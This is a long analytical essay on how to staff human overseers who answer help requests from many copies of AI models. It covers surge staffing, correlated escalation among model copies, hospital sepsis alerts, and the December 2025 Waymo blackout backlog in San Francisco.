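In Hu, Chan and Dong's simulation of the department, the two-stage plan met the same service targets as a single staffing decision and cut staffing costs by 10% to 16%, or $1.6 million to $3.1 million a year. Some of the saving may come from information other than the demand forecast, because the two-stage plan also adjusted staffing to the number of patients already in the department, which a planner who decides weeks ahead can't know. The simulation let managers choose surge staff immediately before the shift, although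 Hu, Chan and Dong expect that requiring a few hours' notice would make little difference.

A large adult emergency department has since tried the method. *Implementing a prediction driven framework for emergency department nurse staffing* (Hu, Chan and colleagues, 2025) compares the department before and after it adopted two-stage forecasts. Staffing costs fell by $162 an hour, which would be about $1.4 million over a full year, without slowing the flow of patients. The study had no simultaneous comparison group, so some of the change could have other causes. Columbia Business School's *AI Driven Nurse Staffing Can Cut Costs and Maintain Patient Access* reports that the department relied less on surge staff and travel nurses, so the savings did not come from calling in more people late.

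### Where can extra people come from?

The quickest way to add staff is to reassign people who are already at work on something that can wait. In a call center, these might be agents who answer e-mails or make outgoing calls and can switch to incoming calls within moments. Ding and Koole report that many centers try this before changing the number of agents. Reassignment costs little at first, but someone has to do the postponed work later, possibly in overtime.

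Another option is an outside contractor who charges for each call. *Staffing Call Centers with Uncertain Arrival Rates and Co-sourcing* (Koçağa, Armony and Ward, 2014) studies a company that chooses its own staff before knowing the arrival rate, then decides for each call whether to send it to the contractor. Using a contractor makes sense if the fee is more than the cost of answering a call with planned staff but less than the cost of losing the caller. The paper's policy sets the company's own staff by a square-root rule and sends new calls to the contractor whenever the number of callers in the system reaches a threshold. The contractor gets a few calls during short busy spells on a normal day, and a large share of the calls on an unexpectedly busy day.

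Koçağa and colleagues proved that the policy is nearly optimal for large centers when uncertainty about the rate is about as large as Poisson noise. In numerical tests it also worked well far outside that range. But they assume that the contractor always has enough people. If one event affects all its clients at once, the contractor loses the benefit of pooling their demand and may run out of people when every client needs help. A contractor that supplied overseers to several companies using the same AI model would have this problem.

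| Source | How soon they can start | What the planner pays | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| People moved from deferrable work | Almost at once | The postponed work, perhaps later overtime | How many people do such work |
| Contractor paid per request | Almost at once, if people are free | A fee for each request | Demand from other clients |
| On-call staff | After they travel or log in | A standby payment, then higher pay | Size of the on-call group |
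| Overtime or agency staff | Often hours | Higher pay | Who is willing to work |

Hu, Chan and Dong extend their model to include an on-call group, in which the planner pays a small amount to each nurse on standby and the surge rate to those called in. The planner has to choose both the base level and the size of the on-call group weeks ahead, so this kind of surge capacity also depends on the early forecast.

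### Do extra people arrive in time?

Extra people can help only if they start before the queue clears. In the earlier example, a pool of 100 people with a normal load of 90 faces a surge of 600 extra requests. If 40 on-call people join, the queue shrinks by ten requests a minute instead of two.

| When 40 extra people start | Last of the 600 waits | Queue clears after | Total waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
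| Immediately | 21 minutes | 1 hour | 300 hours |
| After 15 minutes | 26 minutes | 1 hour 12 minutes | 417 hours |
| After 1 hour | 30 minutes | 1 hour 48 minutes | 732 hours |
| After 2 hours | 30 minutes | 2 hours 36 minutes | 1,068 hours |
| Never | 30 minutes | 5 hours | 1,500 hours |

Extra staff who start after an hour don't shorten the wait for any of the 600 requests in the surge, because the regular staff began answering the last of those after 30 minutes. They still halve the total waiting time, because thousands of ordinary requests would otherwise queue behind the surge. Whether they arrive in time therefore depends on which requests matter most, and an hour is too late if the surge consists of urgent requests from vehicles blocking a road.

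With a normal load of 70 instead of 90, the same pool clears the queue without help in 100 minutes. On-call staff who need two hours to start would find no queue, and the planner would have paid them for nothing.

Late corrections are more useful on a day that stays busy. Suppose a pool of 1,032 people has a load of 1,100 and gets extra staff after two hours. By then about 1,630 requests are waiting, and a new one waits about eight minutes. The square-root rule gives 1,133 people for this load, but they would need another four hours to clear the backlog, while 1,232 people would need about one. The manager therefore has to count the requests already waiting, because a correction based only on the new arrival rate is too small.

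The Melbourne asthma surge falls between these cases. Ambulance calls stayed above forecast for 13 hours, so call-takers who started two hours after the surge began could have helped for most of the night, but they would have been too late to shorten the long waits in the first hour.

The delay also includes the time a manager needs to notice the surge and decide to call people in. The people called in may work more slowly than the regular staff, and Hu, Chan and Dong's model can include this. Suppose on-call overseers don't know the copies' tasks and need ten minutes per request instead of five. If 40 of them start after an hour, they add only as much capacity as 20 regular overseers, and the queue clears after 2 hours 20 minutes instead of 1 hour 48 minutes.

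## Why would many copies of one AI model ask for help at once?

Copies of one AI model are much more alike than a bank's callers, who are different people with different reasons for calling. The copies have the same weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds to an input. Given the same input, two copies respond in the same way, apart from the randomness that most systems add when they generate text. If one copy can't handle a situation, other copies that encounter it probably can't either.

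### A shared threshold for asking

In a simple model of asking for help, a copy estimates the probability that its answer is right and asks a human if that probability is below a threshold. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive the best threshold from two costs:

threshold = 1 − cost of asking / cost of a wrong answer

If a wrong answer costs four times as much as asking, the copy should ask whenever its chance of being right is below 75%.

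They then measured the thresholds of eight language models. Each model read how accurate a simple rule was in similar cases, then predicted an outcome, such as whether a hotel guest would cancel or a lender would approve a loan. It then either acted on its prediction or passed the case to a human. The model's implicit threshold was the accuracy at which it passed half of its cases to a human. This was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for the smaller GPT-5-nano. For two other models, the fitted share of cases passed to a human stayed above half even at perfect accuracy. A model's size did not predict its threshold, so an operator has to measure it.

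Copies of a model have the same threshold for asking for help. They often share much of their environment too, such as a website, a software library or, for robotaxis in a blackout, the streets of one city.

The table shows how 3,000 copies might react if their confidence is normally distributed and 1% of them are usually below the threshold.

| Change | Copies that ask | Requests |
|---|---|---|
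| None | 1% | 30 |
| Threshold rises by half a standard deviation | 3.4% | 102 |
| Every copy's confidence falls by one standard deviation | 9.2% | 277 |
| Every copy's confidence falls by 2.33 standard deviations | 50% | 1,500 |

Each copy asks for help when its confidence falls below a threshold. An unfamiliar situation lowers the confidence of every copy that meets it, and an update can raise the threshold for every copy that installs it. Many copies' confidence is normally only a little above the threshold, so a modest shift in either multiplies the number of requests.

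Training a model to ask for help at the right time can make its copies behave even more alike. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained one model to calculate the costs explicitly, and it then chose correctly in all but one borderline case. If a wrong answer cost four times as much as asking, every copy would switch from acting to asking when the accuracy figure given to the copies fell from 76% to 74%.

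### The variance of many correlated copies

Suppose each of N copies asks for help in a given period with probability p, and any two copies have a correlation of r. One copy contributes a variance of p(1 − p), and each pair has a covariance of r × p(1 − p). There are N copies and N(N − 1) ordered pairs, so the variance of the number of requests is

variance = Np(1 − p) + N(N − 1) × r × p(1 − p)

= Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)r]

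If each of 3,000 copies has a probability p of 0.01 of asking for help, the mean number of requests is 30. If the copies are independent, the standard deviation is 5.4, almost the same as for Poisson arrivals. If the correlation r between any two copies is 0.01, the standard deviation is about 30.

If each copy asks for help with probability p and the correlation between any two copies is r, then when one copy asks, the probability that any other given copy also asks is p + r(1 − p). With p at 1%, a correlation of 0.01 raises that probability from 1% to about 2%. Across the 2,999 other copies, the expected number asking rises from about 30 to about 60.

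| Correlation r | Chance that another copy asks, given that one does | Standard deviation, 3,000 copies (mean 30) | Standard deviation, 30,000 copies (mean 300) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00% | 5.4 | 17 |
| 0.0001 | 1.01% | 6.2 | 34 |
| 0.001 | 1.1% | 11 | 96 |
| 0.01 | 2.0% | 30 | 299 |
| 0.1 | 10.9% | 95 | 944 |

If the correlation comes from a shared probability of asking that changes from period to period, this is the random-rate formula λ + c²λ² in another form, with c² = r(1 − p)/p. An r of 0.0001 corresponds to a rate that is uncertain by 10%, as at a fairly predictable call center, and an r of 0.01 to a rate that is uncertain by about 100%. At that level, adding more copies barely reduces the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean.

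### Why the standard deviation misleads

The formula gives the right variance, but a planner who uses it can still badly misjudge staffing. Suppose that in 999 periods out of 1,000, each of the 3,000 copies asks for help with probability 0.01. In the remaining period, something affects all of them and raises each copy's probability of asking to 0.5. Within any one period, the copies act independently.

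Over all periods, the mean is 31.5 requests and the standard deviation is 47, so the mean plus two standard deviations is about 125. The same calculation for ordinary periods gives 41, so a planner who staffs for 125 has three times the capacity needed in almost every period. The event brings about 1,500 requests, which the same staff would need 12 periods to answer, even if no others arrived.

The correlation between two copies in this example is 0.023, which doesn't determine the size of the event. If the probability of asking instead varied smoothly between periods, following a beta distribution with the same mean and correlation, about one period in 1,000 would bring more than 350 requests. A planner who knows only the mean and variance can't tell whether to prepare for 350 requests or 1,500.

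Past data may not help either. A record of 1,000 periods has a 37% chance of containing no event. The index of dispersion in such a record would be about 0.99, so the planner would conclude that arrivals are Poisson.

It makes more sense to plan separately for ordinary periods and for events that lead many copies to ask for help at once. The square-root rule works for ordinary periods. For an event, the planner needs to know how many copies one cause could affect and what share of them would ask for help. Estimating these requires information about how the operator deploys the system as well as data on past arrivals.

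### How alike are AI models and their copies?

Most measurements of shared behavior cover wrong answers or other choices rather than requests for help. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares different models on multiple-choice questions. When two of the 71 models on one leaderboard were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the wrong answers. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Agreement was higher for models from the same company or with the same architecture, and for more accurate models.

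Random choice is a weak baseline for shared errors, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter baseline, which is how often other models' wrong answers to the same question coincide. It also samples each model several times to reduce the effect of a single lucky or unlucky answer.

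For copies of a single model, the closest measure of r comes from running the same agent repeatedly on the same questions. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, did this 64 times per question for most of their agents. They calculated the share of the variance in success that comes from differences between questions, which is also the correlation between two runs on the same question. On GAIA, a test of reasoning and tool use, the results were:

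| Difficulty | GPT-4o with search | GPT-5 with search |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 0.56 | 0.77 |
| Level 2 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Level 3 | 0.30 | 0.63 |

The more capable model was also more consistent. These correlations are for success, and asking for help could be more or less consistent than success.

They apply only to copies with the same task. If copies with different tasks are independent, the average correlation is the correlation within a task multiplied by the share of pairs that have the same task. With a correlation of 0.5 within a task, the average is 0.01 when 2% of pairs share a task. A set of 3,000 copies would reach that average if it were split into groups of about 60, each with its own task.

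*Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) tested groups of four copies of a model. Each copy had to choose, without communicating with the others, whether to take part in an activity, and the group did best if one third took part. The prompts also contained an identifier, a long random number irrelevant to the task. When each copy had its own identifier, the results were close to those of independent choices. When all four had the same identifier, all four made the same choice in 91% of groups of GPT-6 Sol and 88% of groups of Gemini 3.8 Flash, compared with 19% and 22% for independent choices.

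The average share taking part hardly changed, so an operator who checked only the average would have noticed nothing. But the group's loss, the squared distance from the one-third target, was 3.5 to 3.8 times its value for independent choices. For four copies, the variance formula multiplies the independent value by 1 + 3r, which implies an r of roughly 0.8 to 0.9. This happened because the copies tended to follow a numerical rule, taking part if the identifier was in the lowest third of its possible range.

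In another test, models had to send about 1% of customer requests to human review, chosen at random. Some identifiers began with the time of their creation, so those from the same day had nearly the same leading digits, and their values all fell between 0.5% and 1% of the possible range. GPT-6 Sol sent 37 of 48 such requests to review when the target was 1%, and none when it was 0.5%. Adding hyphens to the identifiers also reduced the number to zero. The requests were synthetic, but reviewers expecting 1% of them would have received 77%, an unintended effect of the identifiers' format.

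In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) studied groups of three or four agents that repeatedly chose whether to draw on a resource with limited capacity. Groups of larger models overloaded it in 72.5% of rounds and groups of smaller models in 53.8%, compared with 26% to 31% for agents choosing at random in proportion to capacity. Mori and Johnson attribute this to the agents reasoning similarly about the same history. The overload rates alone don't establish that, because agents that independently drew on the resource too often would also overload it.

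### Sepsis alerts when COVID-19 arrived

Hospitals had a similar problem before language models were common. Epic Systems, a medical records company, sells software that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and alerts staff when the risk score crosses a threshold. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted these alerts in four health systems before and after each system's first COVID-19 case. It applied the same threshold everywhere and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

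| Week beginning | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks before the first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| First case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 2 weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 5 weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

From three weeks before the first case to three weeks after it, alerts rose by 43% although the number of patients fell by 35%. If the share of patients with an alert had stayed the same, there would have been about 620 alerts a day instead of 1,363. The University of Michigan turned the alerts off in April 2020 after nurses reported that there were too many.

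Nobody had changed the threshold. Hospitals had canceled elective surgery, so the patients who remained were sicker on average, and Wong and colleagues say this can explain why a higher share of them had alerts. They didn't measure whether the alerts were accurate, but even correct alerts would have added to the staff's work.

The rise was sustained over several weeks, so it resembled an unexpectedly high arrival rate more than a sudden surge. The change was also uneven among smaller hospitals, even though they all used the same model. Each hospital had its own staff to respond, but a single pool covering all 24 would have received the combined increase.

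Epic released a second version of the model in 2022. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, according to Epic figures in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026). More than 100 organizations still used the original. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* found that in two county emergency departments in 2023, the original detected only 14.7% of sepsis cases within a six-hour window, and only 7.6% of its alerts were correct.

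The new version was more accurate than the original at all four health systems in the 2026 study, but at a threshold that detected 60% of patients with sepsis, staff would still have to evaluate 21 to 35 alerts to find one case that developed within 12 hours. Each health system had adjusted the model to its own past patients, and the score needed for that detection rate ranged from 14 to 37. This adjustment makes the copies less alike, although the study did not test whether they would react differently to a new epidemic.

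### When an update moves the threshold

An update can increase requests even if nothing changes in the outside world. This happened with Android phones. Between October 2022 and February 2023, an update added a function that calls the emergency number when someone presses the power button five or more times. The phones began to call by accident, often from pockets and bags, and British police received many silent calls.

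*Android smartphone update results in record volume of 999 calls* (Jacques, 2023) reports that the National Police Chiefs' Council believed an Android update was having "a significant impact" on record call volumes, along with other causes. One police force received 169 silent calls in 19 hours one Sunday, according to *UK Police warn Android phone users over emergency call feature* (Dunya News). Devon & Cornwall Police explained that the calls took time to handle because officers try to call back to check whether the person needs help. *Android update blamed for record number of 999 calls* (Cuthbertson, 2023) reports that Google advised users to turn off the emergency call feature until phone makers had fixed the problem.

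People press buttons by accident at different times, so the update raised the average rate of calls without making all the phones call at once. Arrivals may still have been close to Poisson around the new average. An update to an AI model could also raise the average rate of requests, and it could cause a sudden surge if thousands of copies were in the middle of a task when the new threshold for asking for help took effect.

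AI models change between versions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reviews the evidence, including a comparison by Chen, Zaharia and Zou of the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They found large changes on several tasks, although repeated answers from the same version differed only 2.8% and 7.0% of the time. Other researchers put ChatGPT-5 through long conversations twice, two months apart. Whether harmful or helpful behavior predominated differed between the two tests, though the model name was the same. If a company uses such a model through its provider, the model's threshold for asking for help may therefore change without the company installing anything.

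The wording of a shared message can have a similar effect. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) simulated a commute in which 50 copies of a GPT model chose between two roads. Each day's message named the road that had been less crowded the day before. When the message also warned that many drivers might switch to that road, about 96% of the copies took the other one, even though each had its own travel history. Average travel time rose from 64 to 95 minutes.

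In further runs, the copies first received only the previous day's travel times. When the warning replaced these figures, no copy chose the less crowded road in the next round. Groups of people given the same warning stayed near an even split. Models from two other families shifted in the same direction but did not all end up on one road, so the size of the effect depends on the model. *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) found that describing the same situation differently changed the choices of models from three families. An operator can therefore change how often copies ask for help by editing their instructions or the format of their data, without changing the model's weights.

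Testing an update on saved requests can reveal some of this in advance. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deciding when language-model systems should answer or escalate, proposes a simple measure:

D = share of requests for which the old and new versions choose different outcomes

The outcomes include answering, declining and asking a human. For staffing, the direction of the changes matters more than their number. If the old version escalates 1% of requests and the new one escalates those plus another 1%, D is 1% and the workload doubles. If the new version escalates a different 1% instead, D is 2% and the workload stays the same. D also can't predict how the new version will react to a situation missing from the saved requests.

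### Poisson assumptions in models of AI escalation

Models of human oversight often still assume that requests arrive independently. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026) proposes a framework for controlling AI agents while they run, and applies the Erlang C model, which assumes Poisson arrivals, to their requests to humans. Besanson recognizes that a stricter rule for when agents must ask raises the arrival rate, so the rule and the number of staff have to be set together. If nobody answers while an action can still be undone, the system must refuse the action.

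In one of Besanson's examples, a purchase order of at least €50,000 needs approval, and the system refuses it if approval doesn't come within ten minutes. Suppose 3,000 copies working under this rule make a total of 30 requests every five minutes, and each request takes a person five minutes. The offered load is then 30, and the square-root rule with factor 2 gives a staff of 41. By the Erlang C formula, only about 4% of requests wait, and the average wait across all requests is about one second.

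If half of the copies ask at once, those 41 people can answer at most 82 requests in ten minutes. The system would refuse more than 1,400 orders that no human had looked at. Refusing them is safer than approving them automatically, but the Erlang C calculation did not show that this could happen.

*What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (Herbold, 2026) simulates teams of programmers and AI agents week by week. The number of new requests for help each week follows a Poisson distribution, with a mean proportional to the work the agents have completed. The rate rises as the code becomes harder to maintain, though it can never double. Unanswered requests also raise it, so a backlog can lead to more requests. But Herbold assumes that agents of the same type are "statistically identical" and includes no event that stops many of them at once. This omission may matter little for the yearly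 costs of a small team, but it would matter much more for a pool of people who answered the agents of a thousand teams.

Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, model one reason requests for help can rise together. In their model, tasks arrive as a Poisson process and have independent risk scores, but the AI system switches at random between normal and degraded states. In a degraded state, every task is more likely to go wrong, so the best policy passes more of them to humans. They also show that when workload and unreliability are high enough in combination, no policy can maintain safety standards without the queue growing indefinitely.

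A shared state of this kind produces the overdispersion that call centers see on busy days, but not a sudden surge, because in that case only newly arriving tasks lead to requests. But when thousands of copies are already at work, a single event can turn many unfinished tasks into requests within seconds.

### What makes copies less alike

Copies with different tasks usually run into different difficulties, and even copies with the same task may approach it differently. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) describes running six agent configurations ten times each on a set of programming problems. Runs of the same agent on the same problem diverged early, often within the first few percent of their text, and then used quite different strategies. One copy may therefore get stuck on a difficulty that another meets later or never meets.

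However, randomness in each copy's choice does not prevent a surge. In the example with 3,000 copies, each copy decides independently even during the event, but the number of requests has a standard deviation of only 27 around a mean of 1,500.

Different inputs make copies' choices less alike if they differ in whatever the model responds to. In the experiment with groups of four, separate random identifiers made the copies almost independent. Separate identifiers created in the same millisecond did not, because they shared their leading digits. With those identifiers, more than 90% of the copies took part, although the target was one third. An explicit instruction to choose at random and independently reduced agreement among copies that shared an identifier, but 61% to 69% of groups were still unanimous.

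Using several models is a less certain remedy. On a set of identifiers chosen for the test, GPT-6 Sol and two Gemini models made the same choice 91% to 95% of the time, compared with 53% for independent choices, but Ezaki and colleagues did not test groups that mixed these models. Kim and colleagues' results also raise doubt about this remedy, since the most accurate models made the most similar errors even when they came from different companies.

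In the road experiment, the average journey took 95 minutes when all 20 copies received the warning, but 65 minutes when only 5 received it and the rest received the previous day's travel times. The mix helped because the two messages steered copies toward different roads. Warning a quarter of the copies would limit a surge in help requests only if the other three quarters had no reason of their own to ask for help.

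Timing can make a large difference even if every affected copy eventually asks for help. If 1,500 copies reach the same difficulty at random times over eight hours, they add about 16 requests to each five-minute period. With five-minute handling times, the offered load rises from 30 to 46, which a pool of 59 people can handle comfortably. Ordinary work spreads requests out like this, and an operator can spread out those caused by an update by installing it in stages, but a blackout affects all the copies at the same moment.

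## What happened when robotaxis overwhelmed their remote staff?

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation contributed to a blackout across nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, had hundreds of driverless cars in the area. When a car reached a dark intersection, it could send a request for a person to confirm that it was safe to cross. By early evening, requests were arriving faster than Waymo's remote staff could answer them, and some cars waited at intersections.

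### From dark signals to a backlog

The most detailed company account is Waymo's (2026) filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. Waymo explains that its cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop. In some cases, a car also sends a request for confirmation and waits for an answer. *Autonomously navigating the real world*, Waymo's first public account of the blackout, describes this check as a precaution the company introduced when its service was new.

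A slow answer does more harm when the car is waiting at an intersection than at the curb. Aurora designs its driverless trucks to make a safe maneuver, such as pulling off the freeway, if nobody answers a request (Aurora, 2026).

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives the city's account, based on 911 and 311 calls, fire department records and reports from transit operators. The table combines the two accounts.

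| Time | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 12 pm | Some signals are dark, but Waymo's cars have no notable trouble in the first hours | Waymo |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic | SFMTA |
| About 3 pm | Waymo begins returning cars to the depot because its own facilities have lost power | Waymo |
| About 5 pm | Requests for confirmation rise far above their usual level | Waymo |
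| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out, and a disabled Waymo car delays it by 40 minutes | SFMTA |
| 5:32 pm | Firefighters are sent to another fire, and a Waymo car blocks one of their units | SFMTA |
| About 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its ride service | Waymo |
| 6 to 8 pm | Reports of trouble with driverless cars reach their peak | SFMTA |

The worst period for the city therefore came after Waymo had stopped offering rides. Some of the delay may be in the reporting, since people tend to complain only after a car has been in the way for a while. But after the suspension, the cars still had to park or drive back to a depot, and any dark traffic signal on the way could lead to another request to the remote staff.

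Waymo also didn't suspend service as soon as requests rose. According to The Voice of San Francisco, its representatives explained at a city hearing in March 2026 that they wanted passengers to reach their destinations, and that the electricity company's estimates of when power would return had been too optimistic.

### 1,593 stops by 829 cars

At a regulatory conference on January 9, Waymo's representative cited trade secrets in refusing to say how many cars had stalled, Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* reports. Three weeks later, the company disclosed that 829 of its cars had operated in the affected area at some time between noon and 11 pm, and that they had logged 1,593 stoppage events.

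Some later reports confuse the number of stops with the number of cars. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) refers to more than 1,500 confused robotaxis, and a summary of the hearing by SFCTA, the county transportation authority, refers to more than 1,500 stalled cars. About half that many cars were in the area, and they stopped an average of 1.9 times each, although some may not have stopped at all and others may have stopped many times.

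The regulator defines a stoppage event as a stop of at least two minutes in which a car can't proceed without outside help. Waymo cautions that not all the stops happened at dark signals, and that some were due to congestion, other drivers' erratic behavior or routine conditions such as waiting behind another stationary vehicle. It also says it can't always tell whether a car needed the help it received. Waymo did not publish the number of such stops on an ordinary Saturday, so outsiders can't calculate how many the blackout added.

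Over 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. The rest required someone to go to the car. A Waymo spokesperson told KQED that the company's roadside staff or tow trucks retrieved cars 62 times and that emergency workers moved a car in two cases. SFMTA counts at least four cases of emergency workers moving a car.

The small share of cars that needed retrieval could still have taken up most of the staff time. If each of the 62 retrievals occupied one person for half an hour, including travel, they would have taken 31 hours of work in total. Answering one 30-second request for each of the other 1,531 stops would have taken about 13 hours.

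The published figures also leave out how long the stops lasted. A two-minute stop and a two-hour stop each count as one event. SFMTA asked for the durations and locations, which the city would need in order to judge how much the cars had obstructed emergency routes.

### The city's calls to Waymo

Between about 3 pm and 8 pm, the city's 911 dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency workers 31 times. The calls totaled 2 hours and 36 minutes, and SFMTA reports that the dispatchers spent most of that time on hold. One dispatcher was on the line for 53 minutes. The mayor eventually contacted the company directly.

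The dispatchers received 3,978 emergency calls that day, 43% more than average, and the large majority did not involve driverless cars. During those five hours, calls to Waymo took up about half of one dispatcher's time.

The city made 31 calls in five hours, or about one every ten minutes. Those calls alone would not normally overload a hotline with even two or three people. According to SFCTA, Waymo's representatives said the surge in remote assistance requests slowed answers to both hotline callers and cars. The hotline may have depended on the same specialist team that handles collisions, towing and the police for Waymo. If so, calls from the fire department would have competed with requests from the cars. Waymo hasn't published enough about the hotline to settle this.

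The hotline had also failed before, on a smaller scale. On June 8, 2025, dispatchers made five calls totaling 38 minutes without getting an effective response, according to SFMTA. Adding remote staff to confirm dark signals would not necessarily have fixed the hotline problem.

SFMTA found 42 separate reported incidents involving driverless cars after 2 pm on December 20, compared with six on the previous Saturday. For a quarter of them, the reports mentioned more than one car. In seven, a Waymo car blocked a bus or other public transit vehicle, and one of those vehicles was 41 minutes late. The agency considers these figures an undercount because its staff put running the service ahead of writing reports.

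### How many people were there to answer?

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). That is about one agent for every 43 cars. The company has not said how many were on duty during the blackout two months earlier.

Waymo must employ several times the 70 operators that KQED says it does, because keeping 70 people on duty around the clock takes about 290 people working 40 hours a week. Off-duty operators could help in an emergency if they can log in soon enough.

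The 70 agents on duty cannot all answer every type of request. In a letter to Senator Edward Markey, who had questioned seven companies about their remote staff, Waymo said its system matches each request only with an agent certified for that type. About half of the agents are in the Philippines, and those certified for the most complex tasks are all in the United States. The agents also serve cars in other cities, so only some of the 70 could have handled requests about San Francisco's dark traffic signals.

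At the hearing, a city supervisor asked how Waymo could justify relying on operators in the Philippines during an emergency. The operators' distance is unlikely to have caused the backlog, because it adds about a tenth of a second each way and cars were waiting for minutes. The typical one-way delay is about 250 milliseconds for operators abroad and 150 for those in the United States.

The companies have not published the arrival rate of help requests, the figure a planner would need most. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a March 2026 report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, found that all seven companies had refused to disclose how often their remote staff help vehicles. Waymo did tell the senator that it tracks requests by city and time of day and plans staffing from projected trips and mileage. This should work for ordinary variation, but a mileage forecast can't predict a blackout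 that causes many more requests per mile.

Past request rates can also go out of date quickly. In its reply to Markey, the robotaxi company Motional wrote that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6%. As software gets better at handling common difficulties, a larger share of the remaining requests may come from rare events, for which planners have the least data.

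### Why the average doesn't explain the overload

Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. A rough calculation shows how little work this would have been if it had been spread out. Suppose there were exactly 7,000 crossings over the eleven hours, and that every one needed a single confirmation lasting 30 seconds. The offered load would be

7,000 × 30 seconds / 11 hours ≈ 5.3 people

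Both assumptions probably overstate the load. The cars asked for confirmation only in some cases, and Waymo told Markey that the average time from a request to an answer is "a matter of seconds". An average load of five people or fewer should not have overwhelmed a staff of about 70, even if most of them were busy with other work.

The table shows how the load changes under other assumptions. None of these values comes from Waymo.

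| Assumed pattern of requests | People busy on average |
|---|---|
| 7,000 requests over eleven hours, 30 seconds each | 5 |
| Half of them within one hour, 30 seconds each | 29 |
| All of them within 55 minutes, 30 seconds each | 64 |
| Half within one hour, three requests per crossing, 30 seconds each | 88 |
| Half within one hour, one request per crossing, two minutes each | 117 |

Waymo's first account describes a "concentrated spike" in requests, which is the simplest explanation. But if each answer took 30 seconds, even 7,000 requests in the 55 minutes before the suspension would have kept 64 people busy. That would have overloaded Waymo only because many of its agents were busy elsewhere or lacked the right certification.

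If each request took longer to handle, a smaller spike in requests would be enough to overwhelm the staff. An agent looking at a crowded, unlit intersection may need more time than usual to decide whether a car can go. Cars may also have sent more than one request for a single crossing, for example if traffic had changed by the time they received an answer.

Another possibility is that a larger share of the requests needed an answer. Waymo told Markey that its cars normally resolve the vast majority of their requests before an agent replies. In queueing terms, these are abandoned calls, which keep the queue short. At dark signals, the cars waited for an answer. If cars usually resolved 80% of their requests themselves and this fell to zero, agents would have five times as many to answer from the same number of requests.

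Stalled cars could then have caused further requests because they added to congestion, and Waymo lists both congestion and waiting behind a stationary vehicle among the causes of stops. This resembles the self-exciting arrivals of a Hawkes process, but the published data don't include the times of individual requests needed to test this.

If each of the 829 cars had at most one open request, no more than 829 requests could have been waiting at once. At 30 seconds per answer, 70 agents would clear 829 requests in about six minutes and ten agents in about 41. A simple queue for quick confirmations therefore doesn't explain why one car blocked an ambulance for most of 40 minutes, unless very few agents were answering. That car may have had a different problem, since SFMTA describes it as disabled and the ambulance's dispatchers asked when a field team would arrive.

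The overload must have come from some combination of requests arriving close together, requests taking longer or needing repeat handling, and fewer available staff. Waymo could tell from its logs which mattered most, and the remedy would depend on that. For instance, if the main problem was a shortage of agents certified to handle dark signals, training more of the existing staff might have helped as much as hiring.

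### What Waymo changed

In its January filing, Waymo describes two changes aimed at this kind of surge. One is an internal alert that goes off when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. The other is a way to mark a region as having a blackout, so that the cars there receive this information and send fewer requests.

About 55 minutes passed between the rise in requests and the suspension of service, and a steadily growing backlog is more than five times as large after 55 minutes as after ten. The alert saves time by helping managers notice a surge sooner, but it addresses only part of the delay. Managers also hesitated to suspend service because they expected the power to return and passengers were still on their way.

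Marking the region means less work for the staff. Waymo's Chinmay Jain said at the hearing that in a regional outage, cars at dark signals "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). If that works as intended, one decision by a person at Waymo replaces thousands of separate answers, and the number of agents on duty matters much less.

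The drawback is that nobody checks the individual crossings. Waymo cites the 7,000 dark signals its cars crossed successfully, but a person had confirmed some of those crossings, so the total doesn't show how the cars would have done without help. A marking also reaches every car in the region, so a mistaken one could affect all of them.

Waymo also reports changes in staffing, but gives few details. Jain told the supervisors that the company can increase remote assistance to match demand. His colleague Sam Cooper said Waymo had improved its staffing for major incidents, but could not say how many people it had added. SFCTA's summary also mentions more training for hotline staff and a system for deciding which problems to handle first. That system could help emergency crews even without more agents, because a car blocking a fire engine would no longer wait behind hundreds of others.

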